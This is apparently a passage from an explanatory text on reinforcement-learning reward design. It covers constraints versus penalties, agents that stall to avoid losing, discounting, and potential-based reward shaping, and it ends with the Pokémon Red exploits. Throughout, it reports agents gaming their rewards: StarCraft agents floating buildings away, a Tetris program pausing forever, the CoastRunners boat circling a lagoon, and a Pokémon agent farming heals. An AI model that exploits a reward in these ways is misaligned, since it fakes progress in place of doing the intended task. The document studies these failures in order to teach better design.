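In the example with the two routes, suppose the limit is a failure rate of 5 per cent, the step size is 100, and the agent learns the best policy for the current λ before each update. It starts with λ = 0 and takes the shortcut, which fails 10 per cent of the time, so λ rises by 5 per round. At λ = 25, the agent switches to the safe route, which fails only 1 per cent of the time, so λ falls by 4 and the agent switches back. From then on, λ moves between 20 and 28, and the agent takes the shortcut in four rounds out of nine. Its average failure rate is exactly 5 per cent, but it exceeds the limit whenever it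 takes the shortcut.

The best single policy for this limit chooses between the routes at random, taking the shortcut 44 per cent of the time. Its return, excluding failure penalties, is about 7.8, compared with 6.9 for always taking the safe route. A fixed penalty can't reliably produce this mixture. With a penalty below 23.3 the agent always takes the shortcut, and with one just above 23.3 it always takes the safe route. At exactly 23.3 every mixture is equally good, including those that break the limit. Massiani and colleagues make the same point with a two-action example, and conclude that penalties alone are a poor fit for tasks that allow some risk. If the limit is zero and the agent can always avoid failure, a large enough penalty gives the same result as the constraint.

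Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for constraints in deep learning generally. In one test, they trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. None of the 20 fixed penalties they tried came within a percentage point of that target. A self-adjusting penalty did so at 15 of 20 step sizes, with an accuracy of 84 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a fixed penalty that worked. The test also did not involve reinforcement learning, where changing the penalty affects the experience the agent collects.

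Evidence from reinforcement learning is more mixed. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,480 training runs on eight simulated robot tasks. It compares the best of 25 fixed multipliers with two kinds of self-adjusting multiplier, and none was best on every task. The next table gives the results on four navigation tasks for the simple update rule above. Cost is the total per episode for touching forbidden areas or objects.

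| Task | Return (cost), limit 10 | Return (cost), limit 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.8 (19.9) |
| Goal | 6.6 (9.1) | 22.8 (25.5) |
| Button | 0.5 (7.8) | 5.6 (26.7) |
| Push | 0.6 (8.9) | 4.4 (25.4) |

The stricter limit hardly changed the return on Circle, but it reduced the return on Goal by about 70 per cent and on Button by about 90 per cent. A constraint can therefore discourage an agent from attempting the task, just as a large penalty can. With the looser limit, average costs slightly exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks, and Spoor and colleagues warn that individual runs may break a limit even when the average is within it.

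Spoor and colleagues also tested an update that responds to the current excess as well as its accumulated total, which is meant to reduce the swings in λ. On Goal with a limit of 10, it gave a return of 22.3 but an average cost of 27.5, so the agent performed well mainly by exceeding the limit. They tried only one setting, and better tuning might have helped.

A fixed penalty that suits one task may be the wrong size for another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed penalty multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on five tasks. The largest that preserved at least 75 per cent of the return was 1 on one task, 10 on two and 30 on the other two. *CSPO* (2026) points out that even penalties on only the excess over a limit often have to be large and specific to the problem, which can make training noisier and the agent too cautious.

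Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences that the designer is willing to trade against performance, and constraints for firm requirements. One of their reasons is accountability. Relaxing a limit from 1 per cent to 5 per cent visibly changes the requirement, but lowering a penalty from 50 to 20 may look like a technical adjustment. In the example with the two routes, lowering the penalty this way would move the agent from the safe route to the shortcut and make it fail ten times as often.

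## Why do some agents learn to avoid losing instead of winning?

In many games, an agent can delay defeat by stalling, though this brings it no closer to winning. Whether stalling yields a higher return than trying to win depends on the reward for a draw, how often the agent wins when it tries to, and how heavily it discounts a later defeat.

### Buildings out of reach

In the strategy game StarCraft II, two players mine resources, put up buildings, raise an army and try to destroy all of the other player's buildings. In the paper *StarCraft II* (2017), Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues trained agents against the easiest of the game's built-in computer opponents. Agents received a reward only at the end of a game: 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. A game that reached 30 minutes counted as a tie. Both sides played the Terrans, a faction that can lift its buildings off the ground and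 move them.

Vinyals and colleagues tried three neural-network designs and ran each one 100 times with randomly chosen settings. Every run lasted 600 million steps, or roughly 110,000 full-length games at about three actions per second. None of the agents learned to win a single game. The most successful one avoided constant losses by lifting its buildings out of attack range, which made it hard for the easy opponent to win within 30 minutes.

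Other agents' reward was the change in the game's running score, which counts resources, upgrades, units and buildings. Most of these agents kept their first workers mining and built nothing else.

With rewards of 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, an attack that ends in either victory or defeat is better than a certain tie only if it succeeds more than half the time. An untrained agent's chance of winning is close to zero, because it has to pick a long series of sensible actions from about 100 million possibilities at each step. If that chance is 1 per cent, attacking has an expected return of −0.98, so the agent does better by flying its buildings away for a tie, which returns 0.

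DeepMind's next StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, beat professional players in 2019 and reached Grandmaster, the top league for human players. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) briefly describes its training. AlphaStar imitated a range of human strategies and practised against a pool of three types of agent, each matched with opponents in a different way. An agent that starts from human strategies can already build an army and attack, so it doesn't have to discover by chance how to win.

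### What should a draw be worth?

The 50 per cent threshold assumes that a failed attack loses the game. Often it doesn't, since a player may be able to attack and still retreat to a draw. Let p be the chance that an attack wins, q the chance that it loses, and d the reward for a draw, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Without discounting, attacking is better than a certain draw when

p/q > (1 + d)/(1 − d)

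| Reward for a draw | Wins needed per loss | Chance of winning needed if no attack ends in a draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 75% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| −0.33 | 0.5 | 33% |
| −0.9 | 0.05 | 5% |
| −1 | 0 | Any chance above zero |

The usual chess scores of 1, ½ and 0 belong in the second row, because doubling them and subtracting 1 gives 1, 0 and −1. Football leagues moved from the second row to the third when they began awarding three points for a win instead of two and kept one point for a draw.

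Scoring a draw as a loss removes the threshold completely, but it may not help a beginner. The StarCraft agents never won, so this change would have given them −1 in every game. They would have had no reason to stall, but they also could not have learned which attempts were better. Under the original rewards, they could at least learn the difference between surviving and losing.

The change also harms an agent when a draw is the best available result. Suppose a chess player in a bad position can force a draw by checking the enemy king forever, or gamble on an attack that wins 5 per cent of the time and otherwise loses. The gamble has an expected reward of −0.9, so it is worse than a draw valued at 0 but better than one valued at −1. Under normal chess scoring, a player who gambled in 100 such games would score 5 points on average, while one who took the draws would score 50. If the position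 offers no chance of winning, an agent that values draws and losses equally has no reason to defend it.

Penalising draws creates a further problem when both players are learning. If each receives −1 for a draw, the game is no longer zero-sum, because one side's gain no longer equals the other's loss. The agents could therefore learn to throw games, since taking turns to win averages 0 per game, which is better for both than drawing.

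*Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) considers counting repetition as a loss for White, so that there is still one winner and one loser. Under normal rules, a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, and the paper notes that a losing player can use this rule to escape defeat. With the change, White can no longer escape this way, but Black gains a new reason to repeat moves, because repetition wins the game.

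A designer can also score a draw differently from a game that reaches a move limit. In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) had language models play chess against Stockfish, a strong chess program, which was limited to searching 20,000 positions per move. A draw earned half a point, but a game that reached the move limit counted as a loss. A model in a losing position could therefore still gain by forcing a draw, but not by moving its pieces back and forth until the limit. Each model revised its own tools and notes between rounds of games, but its weights stayed fixed, so this was not reinforcement learning.

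### Programs that stopped playing

Perhaps the best-known case of stalling comes from a program that Tom Murphy wrote in 2013 to play Nintendo Entertainment System games. The program uses search rather than reinforcement learning. It analyses a recording of Murphy's own play to find which numbers in the console's memory tend to rise, and it treats further rises as progress. It tries many sequences of button presses in a simulated console, looking up to 800 frames (about 13 seconds) ahead. It commits to the next 10 frames, then searches again.

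The program was terrible at Tetris, a game in which the player packs falling blocks into complete rows. Placing a block immediately earns a few points, so the program piled blocks up quickly and never completed a row. Just before the next block would have ended the game, the program paused it and left it paused.

In his discussion of another game, Bubble Bobble, Tom Murphy suggests that pausing can look attractive because some numbers in memory, such as the current position in the music, keep rising, so waiting probably looks like modest progress. The program once paused that game for about a thousand frames until its search found a good sequence of moves, then resumed and killed three monsters. When it paused Tetris, its earlier moves had left no good sequence to find.

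An agent playing Atari Tennis can also avoid losing by never serving, because a point can't begin without a serve. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced a library of Atari games for training agents, with an optional time limit, partly because such a game of Tennis could go on forever. The paper compared five versions of a standard learning algorithm with a policy that did nothing and with UCT, a search method that could try out moves in advance. The next table shows three games in which doing nothing scored better than any of the learning agents.

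| Game | Doing nothing | Learning agents | Random play | UCT search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 0 | −0.2 to −0.1 | −24.0 | 2.8 |
| Double Dunk | 0 | −23.2 to −13.1 | −15.6 | 24.0 |
| Journey Escape | 0 | −14,731 to −8,441 | −18,202 | 7,683 |

The Tennis scores suggest that the trained agents also avoided playing most points, since random play scored −24, but Bellemare and colleagues don't report seeing them refuse to serve. They say only that simple behaviour can avoid negative rewards in Tennis, while earning a positive one takes fairly elaborate play. In the other two games, the learning agents lost heavily even though doing nothing would have scored 0, so agents don't always learn not to play.

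An agent may also run down the clock to win. In an online discussion, the developers of a platform for training fighting-game agents, posting as DIAMBRA_AIArena, described an agent that learned a sequence of moves to trick the scripted opponent until time expired. They had not specifically rewarded this. The agent had to keep moving because the opponent chases and kills a fighter that stands still. Many fighting games award the round to the healthier fighter when time runs out, which would make this a sound strategy for an agent that is ahead.

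### Why agents stall

Stalling can be optimal under the reward. With rewards of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and no discounting, this happens when no policy wins more often than it loses, as in noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent. It also happens when a player who is ahead can win by letting time run out. In these cases, more training makes the agent better at stalling, and only a change to the reward or the rules will stop it.

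Stalling can also be a local optimum, better than any similar policy but worse than some very different one. This was almost certainly true for the StarCraft agents. The built-in opponent has ten difficulty levels, so a scripted player from one of the higher levels should regularly beat the easiest one and earn close to 1 per game. Refusing to serve in Tennis isn't optimal either, since UCT scored 2.8. Like the wolf that preferred the rock, these agents needed to get better at the task before attempting it would bring more reward than avoiding it. Better exploration, examples of good play or weaker opponents could help them improve without changing the reward.

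Discounting is a third cause, because it makes a later loss cheaper. Suppose an agent can attack now and win with probability p, or hold out for k more steps and then lose for certain. Any chance of winning should be worth taking. But with a loss at −1, holding out is worth −γᵏ, so attacking is better only when

p > (1 − γᵏ)/2

The table assumes ten steps per second.

| Time until the certain loss | Chance needed, γ = 0.995 | Chance needed, γ = 0.9999 |
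|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 20% | 0.5% |
| 1 minute | 48% | 3% |
| 3 minutes | 50% | 8% |

With γ = 0.995, an agent that can delay defeat by a minute therefore behaves almost as if it could get a draw. Oh and colleagues used this discount factor and this number of steps per second for fighting matches of up to three minutes. Their agents also lost reward for every blow they took, so the table does not describe them exactly. The argument rests on arithmetic rather than on an experiment that isolates discounting.

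Rewards of 1, ½ and 0 for a win, a draw and a loss remove the incentive to delay defeat, because a loss is then worth 0 whenever it comes. But discounting makes an early draw too attractive. With a discount factor of γ = 0.995, an immediate draw is worth more than a certain win 139 steps later. Raising γ avoids both problems, although it can make learning slower and less stable.

These causes can be hard to tell apart, as a simulated tennis player shows. In *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, Mohan (2025) built a simplified tennis match in which each type of shot has fixed basic chances of winning the point, losing it or continuing the rally. Early agents got stuck in long defensive rallies and used the safest return, a block, 87 per cent of the time. Mohan attributed this to the penalty for losing a point, which was 5. He reduced it to 1, added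 bonuses for attacking play and gave a reward of 0.05 for each shot that kept a rally going.

The final agent blocked 93 to 95 per cent of returns, more than before, although Mohan describes the resulting play as balanced. It also won at least 98 per cent of its matches. Blocking may simply be a good choice in this simulator. A block immediately wins the point 9 per cent of the time and loses it 6 per cent, compared with 20 and 18 per cent for an aggressive return. Leaving aside fatigue and other adjustments, blocking wins more points overall if the player wins more than about 48 per cent of the rallies that continue. The large penalty may have encouraged defensive play, but removing it could not make attacking the better option.

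### Charging for time

A step penalty reduces an agent's total reward the longer it stalls. Oh and colleagues used one to create three styles of fighter for *Blade & Soul*, an online game with duels of up to three minutes. Every fighter received 10 for a win and −10 for a loss, plus rewards for changes in health, which was measured on a scale from 0 to 10. They varied the penalty per step, the weight on the fighter's own health and a penalty for keeping away from the opponent.

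| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step penalty | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Weight on own health : opponent's health | 5:5 | 5:5 | 6:4 |
| Distance penalty | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Average match | 66.6 s | 91.7 s | 179.9 s |
| Wins–losses against professionals | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |
| Win rate against a standard agent | 59.5% | 63.8% | 63.2% |

The defensive agent's matches ran almost exactly to the 180-second limit. The three styles differ in several rewards at once, so the shorter matches can't be attributed to the step penalty alone. The aggressive agent did best against professionals, partly because human players often need breaks between exchanges and it gave them none. Against the standard agent, over 1,000 matches each, it did slightly worse than the other two. A step penalty can thus help against people without making an agent stronger in general.

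As with the wolf, too large a step penalty can make a quick defeat score higher than a long game. Over a full match of 1,800 steps, the aggressive agent's penalties add up to 14.4 before discounting. Losing immediately without landing a blow would bring a penalty of 20, counting the defeat and the lost health. If the penalty had been 0.012 per step, a full match would have totalled 21.6, and an agent likely to reach a stalemate would have scored higher by losing immediately.

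### Rules against making no progress

A designer can intervene only when nothing seems to be happening, instead of penalising every time step. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) recommends ending an Atari game after five minutes without any reward, with almost no limit on total playing time. One reason was a bug that consistently left BattleZone stuck when there was no time limit, so that more than 20 hours of random actions neither earned a reward nor ended the game. The same thing happened less often in Yar's Revenge.

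*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) argues against removing the overall time limit, because an agent can circle forever in some games, such as Kangaroo. It recommends a 30-minute limit, which also tests whether an agent can score quickly. A no-progress rule works only if it measures the right kind of progress. For example, a rule based on reward never stops a loop that earns a small reward every few minutes. A rule that is too strict may also interrupt an agent during long but useful preparation.

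Ending a stalled game may not discourage stalling unless the agent is also penalised. If an agent refuses to serve in Tennis and the game stops after five minutes, it still gets 0, the result it was stalling for. The Farama Foundation's *Tennis* page describes a penalty in a two-player version of the Atari game, where a player who doesn't serve within three seconds loses a point. The opponent gains nothing, so the game is no longer purely zero-sum. The version history lists "No action timer" from version 2, which suggests that the developers later dropped the rule.

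Mohan cut off tennis matches at 750 steps, gave a small penalty for not finishing, and decided the winner by comparing sets, then games, then points. This avoids ties, but it gives the player who is ahead a reason to stall until the cut-off, so the penalty has to outweigh the benefit of stalling.

### Easier opponents and self-play

Training against weaker opponents raises the agent's chance of winning but leaves the threshold unchanged. Mohan's agents won only 15 per cent of their matches after 1,500 training matches against an opponent of skill 0.50. When the opponent's skill started at 0.40 and rose to 0.50 in three steps, the win rate in the final phase was about 99 per cent. The method needs a suitable range of opponents, and habits that work against weak players may fail against strong ones. Mohan's result provides little evidence about that risk, because skill in his simulator changes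 only the odds of each shot and not the opponent's tactics.

In self-play, an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponent is evenly matched at every stage. Even a beginner then wins about as often as it loses, so attacking is no longer hopeless. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an agent that reached superhuman play in the online strategy game Generals.io with only a reward for winning or losing. The agent's self-play games lasted about 730 turns on average, so a reward that arrives only at the end of a long game does not always lead to stalling.

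Self-play can lead agents into other narrow habits, however. Without extra rewards, an earlier Generals.io agent became too aggressive and easy to exploit. Oh and colleagues dealt with this problem by training their three styles of fighter against one another. In tests against unfamiliar opponents of the other two styles, this shared pool of training opponents raised the defensive agent's win rate from 56.5 to 75.3 per cent, but the aggressive agent's hardly changed, at 64.7 and 64.8 per cent. Oh and colleagues think the shared pool made little difference to the aggressive agent because an aggressive fighter forces every opponent into much the same kind of fight.

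As both copies improve, they may also draw more often. *GameSmith* (2026) trains language models through self-play on zero-sum games, with 0 for both sides in a draw. The paper notes that self-play on noughts and crosses drifts into draws once both sides play well enough. Its training method compares results within a group of games, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every game has the same result. *GameSmith* therefore generates new games and keeps only those in which two simple reference players produce a winner at least 25 per cent of the time. Stronger players may still learn to draw the games that pass.

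## When do bonuses for progress teach the wrong behaviour?

An untrained agent learns almost nothing from a reward that arrives only at the end of a long task. Designers therefore often use reward shaping, which adds smaller bonuses for getting closer to a goal, passing a checkpoint or picking up something useful. The agent then maximises the sum of the original rewards and the bonuses, and it may collect bonuses without finishing the task.

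### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known case is in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, in which Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Randløv and Alstrøm noted that their reward encouraged this, and that a bicycle is also physically very stable on a circle of the right size.

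Suppose the agent earns a bonus of 1 for every metre the bicycle gets closer to a goal 1,000 metres away, with no penalty for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets 60 metres closer on one half of each lap and loses that distance on the other half. It earns 60 per lap, so after 17 laps it has earned more in bonuses than it would by riding straight to the goal, and it can keep circling until the episode ends.

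Whether circling is the best policy also depends on the reward for arriving and on the discount factor. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, uses a step reward of −1, a bonus of 3 for progress and a goal reward of 100. Suppose the goal is ten moves away and a circle takes four moves, two towards the goal and two away from it. A move towards the goal gives 2 and a move away gives −1, so each circle earns 2. Riding straight to the goal earns 10 × 2 + 100 = 120.

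| γ | Circling forever | Riding straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 51.5 | 110.5 |
| 0.995 | 101.5 | 115.1 |
| 0.999 | 501.5 | 119.0 |
| 1 | No limit | 120 |

Circling becomes the better option when γ rises above about 0.996. A faulty bonus can therefore go unnoticed at γ = 0.99 and cause trouble only when the designer raises γ to make the agent plan further ahead.

### Bonuses that cancel

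The natural fix is to make the penalty for moving away equal to the bonus for moving closer. Over one circle, these then add up to 3 + 3 − 3 − 3 = 0, so the agent's total reward consists only of the four step penalties.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, the paper that Klassen's slides present, proved a general version of this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states that look more promising. For a move from s to the next state s′, the agent receives the bonus

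γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to the ordinary reward. Whatever potential the designer chooses, the optimal policies stay the same.

The proof adds up the bonuses over an episode. Let s₀ be the starting state and s_T the final one. With each bonus discounted like any other reward, the total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second also contains +γ²Φ(s₂), which the third cancels, and so on along the whole episode. Only the two ends survive:

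G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, the new return is G − Φ(s₀). The agent cannot affect where it starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same. In any later state s, every action's Q-value likewise falls by Φ(s), so the best action does not change. In a task that never ends, the last term vanishes because γ^T shrinks to zero, provided the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1.

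The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* prove the result for tasks with a fixed number of steps, using costs instead of rewards and allowing the potential to change over time. They subtract the final state's potential on the last step, so the agent loses any bonus it has accumulated for progress.

With discounting, the bonuses around a circle don't add up to exactly zero. Suppose the potential is −3 times the number of moves to the goal, the bicycle starts ten moves away, at −30, and γ = 0.99. The four bonuses on a circle are then 3.27, 3.24, −2.73 and −2.70, and their discounted sum is 1.18. Circling forever and riding straight to the goal both collect exactly 30 in discounted bonuses, so the bonuses give the agent no reason to prefer circling.

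Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that don't have this form. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that the form is necessary if the designer knows nothing about the task, because any other kind of bonus makes a bad policy optimal in some task. A designer who knows the task has more freedom. For example, lowering the reward for an action that is never the best choice can't change the optimal policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) identifies all the changes that are safe in a given task.

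The theorem allows any potential, even a useless one, so the designer must still find one that helps. Ng and colleagues describe how to build potentials from the distance to the goal or from the subgoals completed so far. Klassen explains that the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. In the bicycle example without discounting, that value is 100 minus the number of moves to the goal. A move towards the goal then gives −1 + 1 = 0 and a move away gives −1 − 1 = −2, so the agent can find the best route from its next reward alone. A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is a guess at them. Adding a bonus based on this potential has the same effect on learning as changing the agent's initial value estimates.

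### The potential at the end of an episode

The proof requires the final state to have a potential of zero. Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this must hold for every terminal state, including those in which the agent has failed. Otherwise the agent receives an extra γ^T Φ(s_T), which depends on where and when its episode ends.

The robot that has to reach a door without falling down a stairwell has the same rewards as before. Without discounting, a four-move crossing returns 6 and a fall on the second move returns −12. Suppose the designer adds a potential of 30 minus 5 for each tile between the robot and the door. The starting tile then has a potential of 10, and the stairwell, which is two tiles from the door, has a potential of 20. The designer sets the door's potential to zero but forgets to do the same for the stairwell.

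| Shaping | Return for the door | Return for the stairwell |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | −12 |
| Both endings have zero potential | −4 | −22 |
| Door has zero potential, stairwell has 20 | −4 | −2 |

The mistake makes falling the optimal policy, because a robot that falls keeps the 10 in bonuses it collected on its way to the stairwell, while one that reaches the door loses everything it gained. Correct shaping lowers both returns by 10, so the return for reaching the door stays 18 higher than the return for falling.

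The original theorem holds without this rule only if the agent keeps collecting bonuses after the episode ends. An agent that stayed in an absorbing state with potential Φ would receive (γ − 1)Φ on every later step, and with γ below 1 those bonuses would exactly cancel the leftover term. Real programs stop counting rewards at termination, so they have to cancel that term on the last step.

Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of the same mistake. If every state has the same potential, k, the bonus on each step is the constant γk − k. At γ = 0.99, subtracting 1 from every reward is therefore the same as giving every state, including the terminal states, a potential of 100. This leaves a reward of 100 for ending the episode, as derived earlier from the geometric series. Setting the terminal potential to zero would remove it.

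When a time limit truncates an episode, the program should use the next state's actual potential in the last bonus. The estimated value that the algorithm adds at that point already accounts for this potential, so setting the potential to zero would make the interruption look like a large loss or gain.

### Failing on purpose

Correct shaping preserves the order of the returns, but it can make individual rewards misleading. Suppose the designer of the stairwell robot uses a potential of −5 per tile from the door, with zero at both endings. On its second move, the robot can take a safe step for −1 + 5 = 4, or fall for −11 + 15 = 4. The return for reaching the door is still 18 higher than for falling, but an agent that considered only its next reward would have no reason to prefer the safe step.

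*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* analyses a task in which such an agent would choose to fail. The agent sees a sequence of ten symbols, drawn from four kinds, and must repeat them in reverse order. Its first mistake ends the episode. It receives a tenth of a point for each correct symbol, either immediately or all together at the end, depending on the version of the task.

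In the second version, an agent with three correct answers gets 0.3 immediately if its next symbol is wrong, because the mistake ends the episode, and nothing yet if it is right. An agent that maximises only its next reward has no preference about the first symbol, since a right or wrong answer gives zero. If it guesses the first symbol correctly, it then chooses a wrong second symbol to collect 0.1.

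Shaping with the optimal values corrects this. With γ = 0.99, the value after one correct answer is 0.99⁸, or 0.923, because the full point is nine answers away. A correct second answer raises the value to 0.932, so the bonus, 0.99 × 0.932 − 0.923, is zero. A wrong answer gives 0.1 − 0.923 = −0.823. The agent that looks only one step ahead now answers every question correctly.

This result is about planning, and the trained agents in the paper didn't behave this way. They maximised a discounted return with γ close to 1. Without any shaping, the agents that used GRU or LSTM, the two most established kinds of memory network, repeated the whole sequence correctly about 90 per cent of the time in both versions.

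Stronger discounting would bring the problem back. The paper shows that each further correct answer is guaranteed to increase the return only if γ is above 0.9. At γ = 0.8, an agent that answers all ten correctly has a return of 0.8⁹ × 1 = 0.134, counted from its first answer. One that gets four right and then makes a mistake has a return of 0.8⁴ × 0.4 = 0.164. The agent therefore gets a higher return by failing on purpose than by finishing. Potential-based shaping can't help, because it preserves the optimal policy even when that policy is bad. The designer has to raise γ or reward each symbol immediately.

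### A boat race without a finish

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for getting round it. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon and circled there, timing each lap to hit three targets just after they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players.

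The targets resemble the bicycle's bonus, since the boat can return to the same place with more points than before. Potential-based shaping would stop the circling but would not make the boat race. It preserves the best behaviour under an existing reward, and here there was no reward for the real task because the score was the entire reward. If the points for targets cancelled out, finishing the course would be worth no more than drifting. The agent needed a reward for finishing, and the targets could then have served as one-time bonuses.

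In CoastRunners, the loop scored more than the race, but a loop can disrupt training even when it earns much less than the goal. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* includes the hidden-path task in which agents froze when they received a small penalty for stepping off the path. In another version, agents received about 0.0008 for each return to a square they already knew. Doing this forever would earn at most 0.16, compared with 1 for reaching the goal, so the optimal policy was unchanged. Yet the success rates of five kinds of memory network fell from 14–20 per cent to 2–7 per cent. A bonus of 0.1 for each step of real progress along the path raised them to 26–75 per cent. The paper concludes that what a frequent reward is given for matters more than how often it arrives.

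### Four rewards in Pokémon Red

Long games need many bonuses, which can interfere with one another. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the opening fifth of a 1996 Game Boy role-playing game. The player explores towns and caves, catches creatures called Pokémon and trains them in battle. The agents had to beat the first major opponent (Brock), cross a cave (Mt. Moon) and complete several tasks in Cerulean City. This takes skilled human players about 17,000 button presses.

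The agents received four rewards:

- **Events:** 2 for each important battle, conversation or step in the story.
- **Navigation:** 0.005 for each map square visited for the first time in an episode.
- **Healing:** 2.5 times the fraction of its full health that a Pokémon regains, added up over the party of up to six.
- **Levels:** 0.5 for each level of experience in the party up to a total of 22, and 0.125 for each level after that.

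One event was therefore worth as much as 400 new squares, or restoring 80 per cent of one Pokémon's health. The healing reward had the same fault as the bicycle's bonus. The agent was rewarded for regaining health but not penalised for losing it, so being hurt and healed repeatedly increased its total reward.

Agents that started with a Pokémon called Bulbasaur learned to exploit this by fighting wild Zubats in Mt. Moon. They used an attack called Leech Seed, which drains the opponent's health and gives it to Bulbasaur. Zubat has a similar attack, which drained the health back, so the battles were nearly endless and kept producing healing rewards. Just before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent got another healing reward by going to a Pokémon Center, where the game heals the whole party. In some runs with other settings, agents fought wild Pokémon near their home town and had the player's mother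 heal the party.

Pleines and colleagues then removed or changed one reward at a time and trained each version five times. Agents started with Squirtle, which has an advantage against Brock, unless the table lists Bulbasaur.

| Player | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Heals per episode | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled humans | 100% | 100% | 23 | 1,997 |
| All four rewards | 99% | 85% | 13 | 4,275 |
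| No level reward | 95% | 79% | 12 | 4,560 |
| No healing reward | 99% | 91% | 1.5 | 5,637 |
| No navigation reward | 0% | 0% | 0 | 35 |
| Navigation reward × 10 | 4% | 0% | 0.02 | 3,284 |
| Bulbasaur, all four rewards | 95% | 0% | 399 | 2,283 |
| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 97% | 26% | 9 | 4,787 |

In the two Bulbasaur rows, the agent completed about 6 fewer events and visited about 2,500 fewer squares with the healing reward than without it, which reduced its reward by about 25. It also healed about 390 more times. Leaving aside levels and discounting, the extra healing made up for this loss if an average heal restored just 2.6 per cent of one Pokémon's health.

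Without the healing reward, however, Squirtle agents almost stopped visiting Pokémon Centers, going from 19 visits per episode to 0.04. When a whole party faints, the game sends the player back to the last Center visited, or home if there was none, so these agents had to walk much further after each defeat. They still reached Cerulean City, but only 7 per cent beat Misty, the second major opponent, compared with 27 per cent of agents with all four rewards. Keeping the healing reward and adding a matching penalty for lost health would have made the total reward for each cycle of injury and healing zero. But it would also have penalised the agent in most battles, which it needs to fight to make progress.

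Without the navigation reward, agents hardly left their starting area. When it was ten times as large, they avoided battles and menus to save time for exploring, and rarely beat Brock. Each square counts only once per episode, so an agent can't collect this bonus by going in circles. But the agent keeps the bonus when the episode ends, so the total bonus still depends on how it plays and can outweigh the other rewards.

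The agents with the larger reward also explored less than those with the original one. At 0.05 per square, they collected a total reward of about 164 per episode, while the original agents' routes would have earned about 214. The larger bonus therefore probably led agents to a policy that was poor even at collecting that bonus. Beating Brock opens up new areas, and each event adds 2,048 steps to an episode that starts with 10,240. But with a discount factor of 0.997, rewards more than a few hundred steps away counted for little, so a new square nearby was worth more than a new region much later.

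The same discounting affected agents that could choose their first Pokémon. They consistently chose Charmander, which is worse than Squirtle against Brock but takes one fewer button press to reach. Choosing any Pokémon completes an event, and a one-step delay reduces the value of that event's reward of 2 by about 0.006. Beating Brock also earns a reward of 2, but it takes more than 3,000 steps, so at the moment of choice that reward is worth only about 0.0002, or about 1/25 as much as saving one step.

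Removing the level reward made little difference. Agents reached an average of 4.6 of the seven milestones without it and 4.2 with it, but the runs varied too widely for this gap to mean much. Their strongest Pokémon averaged about level 27.5 in both cases, although agents without the level reward kept smaller parties, averaging 1.6 Pokémon instead of 3.5. Pleines and colleagues suggest that the event reward already encouraged enough fighting, since most events are battles with other trainers. They also found that agents often skipped Misty, perhaps because beating her earned the same reward as collecting an optional potion.

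### A penalty that nobody planned

Peter Whidden, a co-author of the paper, had earlier trained an agent on the same game and described it in a 2023 video. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, he first rewarded the agent for reaching screens that looked new. The agent then ran away from battles and sometimes stood still in front of animated water, which kept producing slightly different images. Whidden added a reward based on the total level of the Pokémon in the agent's party, to encourage it to fight and catch more Pokémon.

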